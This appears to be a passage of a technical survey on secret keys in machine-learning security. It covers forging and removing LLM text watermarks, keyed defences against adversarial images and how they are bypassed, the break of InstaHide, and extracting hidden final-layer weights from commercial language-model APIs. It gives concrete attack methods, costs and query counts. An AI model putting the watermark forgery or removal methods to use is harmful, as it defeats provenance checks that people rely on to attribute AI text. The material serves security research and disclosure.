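| Keys | Forgeries that pass | Marks removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | – |
| 3 | 13% | 36% |
| More than 7 | close to 0% | over 97% |

They conclude that it is hard to find a number of keys that prevents both attacks. However, averaging takes repeated queries for every token, and paraphrasing the text with another model is much quicker. Aremu and colleagues found that the number of keys made almost no difference to how well paraphrasing worked, although they didn't test averaging. For a provider worried mainly about false attribution, the averaging attack seems a weak reason to use only one key.

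The forgery figures are less certain than they look in the table. Pang and colleagues' detector accepted a text if any key matched. When Aremu and colleagues tried that rule with three keys, 50 to 70% of forgeries succeeded instead of 13%. Pang's attacker collected only 2.2 million tokens, and Aremu's provider used a bonus of 4, which leaks more than a bonus of 2. With the exactly-one rule, the success rate in Aremu's test fell to between 5 and 35%, which means that much of the protection comes from the rule, not the extra keys alone.

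### KeyedLex and the attacker who reads the design

Carmona and colleagues judge each watermark by its worse result against forgery and removal, because an attacker who knows the watermark's design can pick whichever attack works better. They propose KeyedLex, which uses several secret lists within one response.

KeyedLex sorts sentences into four groups by their mix of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words. The groups are public, but each has its own secret green list. A sentence's group determines which list the software uses for the next sentence. "My sister bought a red car" and "My uncle sold an old boat" have the same mix, so the software uses the same list after either one. Rewording a sentence changes its words more often than its grammar, so the list often stays the same.

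The detector also tries all four lists on every sentence, in case an edit has changed the group. For a sentence of n tokens, g of them on a given list, it computes

λ = g · ln(p/γ) + (n − g) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list and p is the share of tokens expected on it in a marked sentence. Suppose γ is 50% and p is 70%. A 20-token sentence with 16 tokens on the list scores 3.3, which means it is about 28 times as likely if the software used that list as if it used none. With 10 tokens on the list, it scores −1.7.

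For each sentence, the detector combines the four scores, giving most weight to the list that the previous sentence's grammar points to. It then drops the lowest 40% of these combined scores and adds up the rest.

Carmona and colleagues tested the watermarks on two models, with detectors set to flag 5% of ordinary texts. The last column shows the share of the detector's advantage over random guessing that was lost after the most damaging edit.

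| Watermark | Forgeries that pass | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list | 100% | 15–18% |
| List set by the previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| SynthID-Text | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex | 33–56% | 53–60% |

KeyedLex's worst result is better than the worst result of any other scheme compared, but this ranking is somewhat arbitrary because it weighs a share of accepted forgeries against a share of lost signal. KeyedLex forgeries pass about six times as often as SynthID-Text forgeries, so SynthID-Text is the better choice for a provider that mainly fears false attribution. On one of the models, a stricter detector set to flag 1% of ordinary texts recognised 87.5% of untouched KeyedLex texts and all untouched SynthID-Text texts.

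Stripping all punctuation from a text removes about half of KeyedLex's signal, because the detector can no longer find where sentences begin. Reading the text in blocks of 20 tokens solves this, but then a forger who counts words succeeds 54% of the time instead of 30%.

KeyedLex resists averaging over keys fairly well. An attacker who repeatedly reworded the previous sentence to trigger other lists reached only about two of the four, and the detector still recognised 59% of the resulting texts. When the list depended on the previous sentence's words rather than its grammar, the detector recognised 27%.

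A forger who knew the provider's exact sentence groups did little better than one who worked them out independently, so the provider can safely publish the groups. A forger with the secret lists passed 56% of the time, but a thief who had the lists could do better by using the published method to run the detector and revising a text until it passed.

### Replacing keys over time

Under key rotation, the provider uses each key for a limited period, then replaces it. Someone who has learned last month's pattern can't add this month's mark. But the provider must keep the old keys to check old texts, and Aremu and colleagues point out that it must adjust its thresholds for all of them.

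A provider that changes keys monthly has 60 keys to check after five years. If the check for each key wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary texts, all 60 together wrongly flag about 5.8%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the detector must require about 130 green tokens in a 200-token text, slightly more than the 122 required with a single key.

Forgers can keep using a retired key for as long as the detector accepts it, as with a leaked image watermark. The detector could report when the key was in use. This would expose a forged text that mentions later events, but not one that could have been written during that period.

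Keys also have to be rotated before an attacker can collect enough responses, which may be as few as 10,000. Desyatirikov's tests suggest that Claude's keys stayed in use for about two months, which is ample time to collect that many. For a learned image watermark such as SynthID, each key change would mean training a new encoder.

Changing keys on a schedule also sorts the samples by key for the attacker, since all the responses from one period share the same one. A provider that wants both kinds of protection has to choose at random among several keys within each period.

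Once the provider rotates out a stolen key, the thief can no longer add the current mark but can still forge texts that appear to date from before the change.

### Finding traces of forgery

A forger who learns the green lists from samples learns them best for common phrases, so green tokens in forged text are more frequent in common phrases than in rare ones. A provider with the real key knows the green lists for all phrases. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) used this difference to test whether texts that the detector has already accepted are forged.

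The test marks each token as green or red and looks up how often the token and its context occur together in a large collection of ordinary text. It then computes S, the correlation between colour and frequency. Genuine text can also have a correlation, because in very common phrases the next word is often so certain that the watermark can't affect it. To allow for this, the provider gives the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to its own marked model, has the model continue, and computes S for the new text. For two texts of T tokens each, the test statistic is

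Z = (S_suspicious − S_new) / √(2/T).

Suppose the two correlations are 0.10 and −0.02. With 500 tokens, Z is about 1.9, too low to reject the text at the 1% level. With 3,000 tokens, Z is about 4.6, which is high enough.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested two kinds of forger on red-green watermarks with contexts of one to three tokens. They set the test to wrongly reject 1% of genuine marked texts.

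| Tokens tested | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

The provider can reach these lengths by joining several texts from the same source. The test therefore suits a campaign of forged articles better than a single forged email. It needs no change to the watermark, so it also works on text already in circulation.

Gloaguen and colleagues don't guarantee that the test will catch future forgers, and suggest that a forger who learns the lists adaptively might avoid leaving these traces. A forger with the stolen key leaves none, because they know the colour of every token in rare phrases as well as common ones. The researchers acknowledge that such forgeries are hardly distinguishable from genuine marked text.

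### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature uses two keys. The provider signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that can't produce new ones. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) gives the usual requirement that someone who has seen a signed message can't sign a different one without the secret key.

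Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in the text itself. The software:

1. lets the model write a short opening of 16 or 32 characters;
2. computes a hash of the opening, which is a short digital fingerprint, and signs it;
3. scrambles the signature, which has 328 bits, so that it looks random;
4. writes the rest in short blocks, trying different continuations until the hash of each block gives the next bit or two of the signature.

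Anyone can recompute the bits from the text and check the signature with the public key, without having to trust the provider's detector or send it a private document.

One signature takes about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which is longer than most chatbot answers. It is also fragile. Each hash depends on all the earlier blocks, so one changed word can spoil every bit that follows. The scheme guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch twice as long as the signed passage survives. Fairoze and colleagues concede that the mark is easy to remove.

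The protection against forgery also has a gap. The signature covers only the opening and the hash functions are public, so the published algorithm lets someone copy a signed opening and write a different continuation that carries the same signature bits. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a forgery and the genuine texts have no shared stretch as long as the opening. Fairoze and colleagues say a provider can choose a longer overlap, but the same setting also lengthens the blocks and so the whole signature.

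*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* sets a stricter goal. The detector should accept a text only if it closely resembles a passage that the model wrote. Its signatures use a special hash that can show whether two strings differ in only a few places. The construction tolerates replaced symbols but not inserted or deleted ones. It can also recover the original passage, so a reader could see which words someone had changed to reverse its meaning.

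A signature detector contains only public information, so breaking into it doesn't help a forger. But someone who steals the signing key can sign any text until the provider withdraws the matching public key. After that, nobody can be sure whether an older signature is genuine without other evidence of when the text appeared.

### Publishing half of the key

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) judge that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. As a compromise, they propose using two ordinary watermark keys and picking one at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private.

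A forger who uses the public detector can raise only the public score. The provider tests the text with both keys and checks whether the difference T = S_public − S_private is too large to be due to chance. To do this, it randomly flips the sign of each token's contribution to T many times and counts how often the new total is at least as large as the original.

Milis and colleagues tested forgers who could read the public key's score for every token and knew about the provider's private checks. The forgers replaced up to 20% of the words in human-written answers, and almost all of the results fooled the public detector. When the forgers stopped soon after crossing its threshold, 41 to 45% of the forgeries also passed the private checks. When they pushed the public score much higher, the imbalance made the forgeries easier to detect, and 29% passed.

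Limiting the public detector to yes-or-no answers should prevent most of this. In a related test, forgers who got only these answers succeeded about 1% of the time or less, even though the detector used the whole key. But if the provider releases the public half as a program, anyone can read the token scores from it.

The public half adds less to the risk of removal, because ordinary paraphrasing without a detector already removed the mark from 81% of texts. If someone steals the private key as well, they can raise both scores equally, so the check won't detect an imbalance.

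## Secret image transformations: defences against adversarial examples, and InstaHide

Other machine-learning systems besides watermarks also depend on secret values. Some researchers have scrambled every picture under a secret key to try to stop people from fooling image classifiers. Others have tried to hide private photographs by blending and scrambling them before training a model on them. Attackers got around both defences, mostly without finding a key.

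### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) shows a photograph that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 48% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labels it a mosquito net with 99.99% confidence. The same technique could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

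Given a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and no colour value changes by more than ε. Researchers often set ε to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Such small changes work because they add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the score for "cat" is calculated by adding some of these values and subtracting the rest. Moving every value up or down by 8 levels at random typically changes the score by about 440, but moving each one in the harmful direction changes it by 24,576.

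The attacker finds the harmful directions from the gradient, which tells them how the classifier's error responds to each value. The simplest attack takes one step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where L is larger the less the classifier believes the correct label. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

### Shuffling pixels under a key

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy of the University of Geneva proposed hiding these directions with a key. Their defence puts the pixels of every picture into a secret order before the classifier sees them, both in training and in use. The classifier can still learn, because a given pixel always ends up in the same place. An attacker may work out that the value in position 17 should go up, but not which pixel of the original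 picture that is. If the attacker guesses, about half of the changes push the score the wrong way, and together the changes do little more than random noise would.

Under attack, an ordinary classifier misclassified 92 to 100% of pictures of handwritten digits, while the classifier that used shuffled pictures misclassified 9 to 18%. Each picture has 784 pixels, too many for anyone to try every order. Taran and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing everything except the key, and they didn't consider attackers who have the key. They conceded that anyone who could see the shuffled pictures would easily work out the key.

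Shuffling a whole photograph destroys the shapes in it. AprilPyone and Kiya report that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier using this method got only 10% of pictures without adversarial changes right. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), they had already proposed shuffling values only within small blocks and leaving the blocks in place. Every block uses the same secret order, which for the 48 colour values in a block of 4 by 4 pixels is one of about 10⁶¹ possible orders.

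In the later paper they also tried inverting half the values in each block, so that v becomes 255 − v, and replacing half of them using an encrypted lookup table. The encrypted version did best under attack. It correctly classified 92.3% of untouched pictures and 91.5% of attacked ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 72.2% and 71.4% on ImageNet. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier on attacked pictures. A fast version scored 83.8% and 46.4% on CIFAR-10.

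These figures are for attackers who guess the key wrongly. AprilPyone and Kiya give no figures for an attacker who knows the key, but the result for shuffling is easy to predict. The attacker can shuffle the picture, compute the changes that fool the classifier, and put the pixels back in their original order. The classifier is then no better protected than an ordinary one, which the study's gradient attacks fooled every time.

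### Getting around the key

An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can search for the key by trial and error. AprilPyone and Kiya tested this themselves. Their attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier gets more pictures right. Ten rounds take at most about 11,000 swaps, while inversion has 3 × 10¹³ possible keys. This was enough to fool the classifier on 78% of pictures when it used inversion, but on only 3 to 4% when it used shuffling or encryption.

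The search probably works because a nearly correct inversion key makes the classifier nearly right, so the attacker can see at each step whether they are getting closer. A good cipher prevents this because a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. The encrypted version has as many keys as the inverting one, so the number of keys is a poor measure of how safe either is.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed that an attacker with the weights doesn't need the key at all. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, replaced the secret step with a small network h and trained it to minimise

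average of L(f(h(x)), y),

while leaving the classifier f unchanged. The training teaches h to turn ordinary pictures into something f recognises, whether or not it resembles the secret transformation. The attacker can then compute gradients through both networks and use them against the real system.

This bypass reduced accuracy against block shuffling from 97% to zero. Taran and colleagues had foreseen such a bypass, but thought it impossible without access to the shuffled pictures. Rusu and colleagues needed only the weights and the original training pictures with their labels. Like watermark stealing, the method builds a usable substitute for the secret instead of recovering it.

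An attacker who lacks the defended classifier's weights can still train a substitute classifier and use the pictures that fool it. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of substitute, as Rusu and colleagues found when they attacked their own keyed defence, LINAC. LINAC fits a small network to each picture, always starting from the same secret random numbers, and gives the classifier that network's internal values instead of the pixels.

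LINAC classified 93% of unmodified images correctly. Attacks built on an ordinary classifier reduced its accuracy to 82%, and attacks built on ten LINAC classifiers with guessed keys reduced it to 76%. But attacks built on a single adversarially trained classifier, which had no key, reduced it to 39%, and the bypass reduced it to 35%. A designer who had tested only the first two attacks, which use the more obvious substitutes, would have overestimated LINAC's accuracy under attack by about a factor of two.

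A secret key also gives little protection if the model hardly depends on it. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) adapted a publicly available classifier to shuffled pictures in two ways. One retrained all 87 million weights, and the other used LoRA, which trained only 1.4 million. Their attacker adapted the same public classifier with a guessed key. The resulting attack barely affected the fully retrained model, but it reduced one LoRA model's accuracy to under 1%. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully capture the secret transformation.

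The table compares the main tests. The first three used CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, and the last two used ImageNet with changes of up to 4 levels.

| Defence | Tested by | What the attacker used instead of the key | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling | AprilPyone and Kiya | a guessed key | 92% | 90% |
| Block shuffling | Rusu and colleagues | a trained bypass | 97% | 0% |
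| LINAC | Rusu and colleagues | a trained bypass | 93% | 35% |
| Block shuffling, all weights retrained | MaungMaung and colleagues | a substitute with a guessed key | 82% | 80% |
| Block shuffling, LoRA | MaungMaung and colleagues | a substitute with a guessed key | 80% | 0.7% |

An attacker can also average over possible keys, looking for one change that fools the classifier under many of them and is therefore likely to work under the real one. The evidence for this attack is weaker. AprilPyone and Kiya tried it on their own three defences with 30 guessed keys, and it fooled them on only 2 to 5% of pictures.

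*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a similar attacker for a system that tries to detect adversarial examples using a fixed secret string of bits. The attacker treats the string as a random draw from several plausible distributions, each with a different share of 1s, to allow for different ways the defender might have chosen it.

Finally, an attacker may need only the classifier's outputs, because an online service applies the true key to every picture it receives. Exact scores help the attacker here, as they do with a watermark detector. An attacker who changes one value at a time needs 3,073 queries to estimate the whole gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture, but practical attacks can use fewer by changing many values at once.

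AprilPyone and Kiya excluded this attack by assuming that no outsider sees an answer computed with the true key. Taran and colleagues let their attacker see the answers but left gradient-free attacks for future work. So the high accuracies in the early papers don't show how safe a public service would be.

Adding fresh random noise to the scores gives limited protection because, as with watermark detectors, an attacker can average it out. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that instead shifts what the attacker sees in a consistent, misleading direction, which averaging doesn't remove. The defence withstood averaging and an attack that tries to learn the defence's pattern, although according to the paper this doesn't prove that the fixed shift was the reason.

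### Is a secret key a fair assumption?

Proponents of keyed defences reply that a key is a legitimate advantage. Taran and colleagues argue that every secure system contains some secret, and that a defence with none is unlikely to be practical. AprilPyone and Kiya cite 2019 guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues for testing defences against adversarial examples, which allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it. They say their key qualifies, because the defender can replace it by retraining the model, and neither the model nor the training data reveals it.

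The principle is sound, and their papers state the assumption openly. But the bypass works without extracting the key, and an attacker who can get the new weights after the key is replaced can train a new bypass. In practice the defence depends on keeping the weights secret as well as the key.

AprilPyone, who also publishes as MaungMaung, later acknowledged that carefully designed attacks can get past the earlier defence. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya therefore also keep the weights of the classifier's first and last layers secret. They train five versions of these layers, each with its own key, and pick one at random for every query.

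In tests by MaungMaung and colleagues, the attacker built a copy of the system with guessed keys. Attacks based on one key succeeded on 8.5% of pictures, and averaging over five keys raised this to 14.8%. That is still low, but the defence also cut accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 80% to 72%, and the researchers say it needs further testing against adaptive attacks.

Another proposal is to give every device its own key, as Taran and colleagues suggested for self-driving cars. Someone who takes one car apart could then fool that car but perhaps no others. MaungMaung and colleagues needed about 15 hours on four GPUs to retrain a full model for each key. LoRA models take less computation to train, which would make it much easier to give many devices their own keys, but unlike fully retrained models, they could be fooled by attacks made using a model with a different key.

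Comparisons with adversarial training need care for the same reason. The best fully retrained model kept 81% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the best adversarially trained model. But adversarially trained models face attackers who know everything about them, and MaungMaung and colleagues call the comparison unfair.

### How InstaHide works

InstaHide uses secret transformations to protect the training pictures instead of the classifier. Suppose a hospital wants another organisation to train a model on its scans without seeing them. Cryptographic methods can do this but add a lot of computation. In 2020 Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed InstaHide, which needs much less computation and won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize.

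For each encoding, the software:

1. takes two private pictures and, in the strongest version, four pictures from a large public collection;
2. chooses six random weights that add up to 1 and blends the pictures pixel by pixel;
3. flips the sign of each value in the blend at random.

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, with mid-grey at 0. If a private pixel of 0.8 has a weight of 0.25, it contributes 0.2 to the blend. The other five pictures might bring the total to 0.3, which the software publishes as either 0.3 or −0.3. The software also blends the labels of the private pictures with the same weights, so a model can learn from the result.

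A model learns well only if it is trained on many versions of each picture, so the software encodes every private picture again for each pass through the data, typically 50 or 100 times. Each encoding uses new weights, public pictures and signs, but the private pictures stay the same.

The designers claimed that an attacker's work would grow as |P|ᵏ, where |P| is the size of the public collection and k is the number of pictures in a blend. With 10,000 public pictures and k = 6, that is 10²⁴ operations. They published 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures and challenged others to recover the originals.

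### Recovering the challenge pictures

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100 images. They first removed the random signs by taking the absolute value of every number, so 0.3 and −0.3 both became 0.3. This discards only whether each blended pixel was lighter or darker than mid-grey.

Carlini and colleagues then worked out which encodings shared a private picture. There were 50 times as many encodings as private pictures, and each encoding contained two private pictures, so each private picture appeared in about 100 encodings. The researchers trained a neural network on their own pictures to judge whether two encodings shared a private picture, and it was right 91% of the time.

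That isn't enough by itself, because only about 4% of the pairs in the challenge share a picture. If the network errs equally often on both kinds of pair, about 70% of the pairs it links are wrong. But 100 encodings that contain the same picture should nearly all resemble one another, while false matches are scattered. The researchers therefore built up groups in which every encoding was similar to all the others. They then trained a second network to compare an encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96%. Finally, they assigned each encoding to exactly two groups.

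Simply averaging a group already gives a recognisable picture, much as averaging marked images brings out a fixed watermark. To get a better one, Carlini and colleagues wrote the encodings as a set of equations. Without the sign flips, these would be

E = M·X + noise,

where E holds the 5,000 encodings, X the 100 unknown pictures, and M the weights of the two private pictures in each blend. The public pictures are the noise. The attacker can read most of the weights from the blended labels, because a label that is 25% cat and 20% lorry gives both weights. If the two private pictures have the same label, the attacker assumes equal weights.

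The attack searches for the pictures X that leave the least noise. Since the signs are missing, it tries both signs for each value and keeps the one that leaves less noise. A network with 73 parameters then corrects the colours.

The attack on the challenge took under an hour. A similar test on CIFAR-10, also with 100 pictures and 5,000 encodings, took two hours on a GPU and two on a CPU. These times apparently exclude training the first similarity network, which the researchers did once for all their attacks.

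Blending in more public pictures made the attack work better, although InstaHide's designers had expected it to increase security. The sum of many unrelated pictures looks more like the random noise that the attack's equations assume. Carlini and colleagues say InstaHide would still be broken even with more than 100 pictures in each blend.

InstaHide's designers gave Carlini and colleagues feedback on early drafts of the paper. The designers had also argued that releasing fewer encodings of each picture would make the method safer, and the researchers tested that claim separately.

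### A key recovered outright

The researchers also broke the challenge by finding a secret value, the seed of the random number generator. InstaHide's software used a standard generator that isn't meant for security, and its seed had only 32 bits. Testing one seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so trying all 4.3 billion took 120 hours of processor time, or a little over an hour on 100 processors.

The seed revealed the weights, the signs and which private pictures were in each blend. Carlini and colleagues could then reconstruct the pictures more accurately. Because the designers hadn't released the originals, they could use these reconstructions to check their earlier results. If the public pictures are also known, the method recovers every pixel exactly. The researchers confirmed this on CIFAR-10 but couldn't try it on the challenge.

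A secure random number generator would stop this attack but not the main one. The designers could also have published absolute pixel values instead of flipping the signs at random. In theory, both methods hide the same information, but anyone with the seed can undo the flips, while taking absolute values removes the signs permanently.

### Fresh randomness and reused secrets

InstaHide and the classifier with five keys both add fresh randomness to each sample but reuse the same secrets. In the InstaHide challenge, the software drew about 15 million random signs, one for every published value. But the 100 private pictures contain only about 307,000 values, so an attacker has 50 published values for every unknown one. New weights and signs can't prevent the attacker from combining the published values. Drawing one of five keys for each query is limited in the same way, because the same five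 sets of secret layers handle every query. Lee and Chang's image watermark differs because the software uses each secret rotation only once.

Releasing each private picture only once isn't always enough to protect it. Carlini and colleagues also attacked a version of InstaHide that does this, blending each private picture with three public ones. They trained a network to restore the missing signs, then compared the blend with all 9,900 public pictures to find the closest matches. In 69% of cases they identified all three public pictures, and subtracting these left a nearly perfect copy of the private one. The attack needs the complete public collection, so even with a single release, InstaHide's security depends partly on keeping that collection secret.

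The same paper proves that no encoding can hide everything about a picture if people can still train accurate models on it. Someone could train one model on the encodings to recognise animals, another to recognise outdoor scenes, and so on. Each model's output reveals something about the picture behind an encoding, and enough outputs show which of two candidate pictures it contains. The proof doesn't rule out an encoding that prevents full reconstruction, the weaker goal that InstaHide failed to meet.

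## Recovering hidden parameters of production language models through their APIs

The attacks on secret image transformations mostly bypassed the secret, but two groups of researchers recovered hidden numbers from commercial language models using only their APIs. An API is the interface through which customers' software sends prompts and receives answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, copied the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently.

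Companies keep their models' weights secret, and every answer depends on those weights. The weights can therefore leak in much the same way as a watermark key, although they aren't drawn at random as a key is.

### A long answer from a short vector

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, which makes about 100,000 numbers for GPT-4. It doesn't work these out separately. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a hidden vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the final layer turns that list into logits:

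ℓ = W·h.

Here h is the hidden vector and W is a table of weights with one row per token. The length of h is the model's width.

A small example model has a vocabulary of four words and a width of two. It computes a word's logit by multiplying the first number in the word's row by the first number in h, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results. After prompt 1, the logit for "grey" is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3.

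| Word | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| cold | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| mild | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| grey | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns. The third of these is twice the first minus the second, so it adds nothing new, and neither will any later column. If the four logits could vary freely, it would take four columns before later ones added nothing. The number of independent columns is the rank of the table. Here the rank is two, so the outsider learns that the width is two.

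In real models, rounding prevents any column from being an exact mix of the others. Both groups therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of responses and measures how much the responses vary along each one. The variation drops sharply once the number of directions exceeds the width. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and estimated the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, because the responses barely vary along 11 of its directions.

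The same columns also reveal the final layer. The outsider can use the first two as a substitute for W, with the rows (2, 1) for "sunny", (1, 3) for "cold", (3, 4) for "mild" and (3, −1) for "grey". With a hidden vector of (2, −1), this substitute gives exactly the logits for prompt 3. All the rows differ from the real ones, but only by a change of coordinates, so the relations between words are the same. In both versions, the row for "mild" is the sum of the rows for "sunny" and "cold".

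The attacker gets W·G, where W is the final layer's weight matrix and G is an unknown square matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot recover W exactly from a transformer's outputs alone, because a model with a different final layer, and earlier layers adjusted to compensate, would give the same outputs for every prompt.

### Five probabilities at a time

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities (logprobs) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which helps steer or restrict what a model writes.

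Those two features were enough together. If an attacker adds a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, they join the most likely token R in the top five. For each of the four, the attacker can then compute

ℓᵢ − ℓ_R = logprobᵢ − logprob_R − B.

Softmax shifts all the logprobs by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels that shift. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per response. Finding only the model's width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width.

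OpenAI's API also gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues found that the gap between the two most likely tokens identifies which version answered. Accounting for these variations raised their estimated cost of mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo from $512 to $2,724.

Once an attacker has the final layer, they need far fewer queries to read each later response. In the example, the logit for "grey" is always twice the logit for "sunny" minus the logit for "cold", so the attacker can calculate it without querying the API for it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cut the queries per response from 25,000 to about 800.

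### The models and the bill

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

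OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Copying the final layer took under 20 million queries for ada and under 40 million for babbage. After the researchers allowed for the unknown matrix G, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They did not copy the other three models' final layers, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data they had collected.

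Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo from nearly 6,000 responses collected in February 2024. The variation in these responses dropped sharply between directions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the real width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses would add false directions. From that width, they inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. The guess is weaker than the measurement, because the widths of babbage-002 and two of the original LLaMA models aren't powers of two.

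### Everything below the final layer

In LLaMA 65B, the final layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Neither group recovered anything from the layers beneath it. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that a single non-linear step breaks the rank argument. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer, beyond a good hint about the model's size.

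Recovered parameters can help with other attacks. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full set of next-token probabilities reveals the model's hidden vector, up to a linear transformation, and uses this to reconstruct prompts that a provider has kept secret.

An attacker can in principle narrow down G as well. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final layer, which puts it on a sphere, and the final layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid would leave only a rotation unknown. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The computation is a bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson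 et al. completed it for a model of width 64 and extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years.

They suggest using this difficulty by treating the ellipsoid as a secret key. A provider could give it to a trusted third party, who could then tell from the probabilities at a single step whether the model had produced them, whereas a text watermark needs evidence from many tokens. The check works only if someone has kept the probabilities along with the text. As with most watermark keys, anyone who can use the key to check outputs could also use it to forge them.

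Someone may be able to imitate a model without recovering its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty found a looser version of the same low-rank pattern across whole prompts and responses. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsensical. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a model that followed the pattern exactly would be equivalent to a much simpler kind of network. Real models follow it only approximately.

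### Disclosure and the first API changes

Carlini and colleagues discovered the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published their work.

Both companies restricted queries that combine a bias with logprobs. The attack is still possible, but roughly ten times as expensive. An attacker who can set a bias but can't see probabilities can raise one token's bias until the model picks that token. The bias at which the model switches equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. An attacker learns a watermark from a yes-or-no detector in a similar way, by finding where the answer changes. The best version of the logit attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25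 when the attacker could also see logprobs. Anthropic was never vulnerable, because it hadn't offered a bias setting.

Finlayson and colleagues didn't think providers needed to change anything. They pointed out that customers can use the leak to detect unannounced updates. If the logits change but still fit the old final layer, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they no longer fit, the final layer has changed. Providers evidently didn't think this benefit justified leaving the leak open.

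### Access to token probabilities in 2026

The main providers now reveal much less. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation, for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the logprobs and bias settings as ignored and the logprobs field in a response as always empty.

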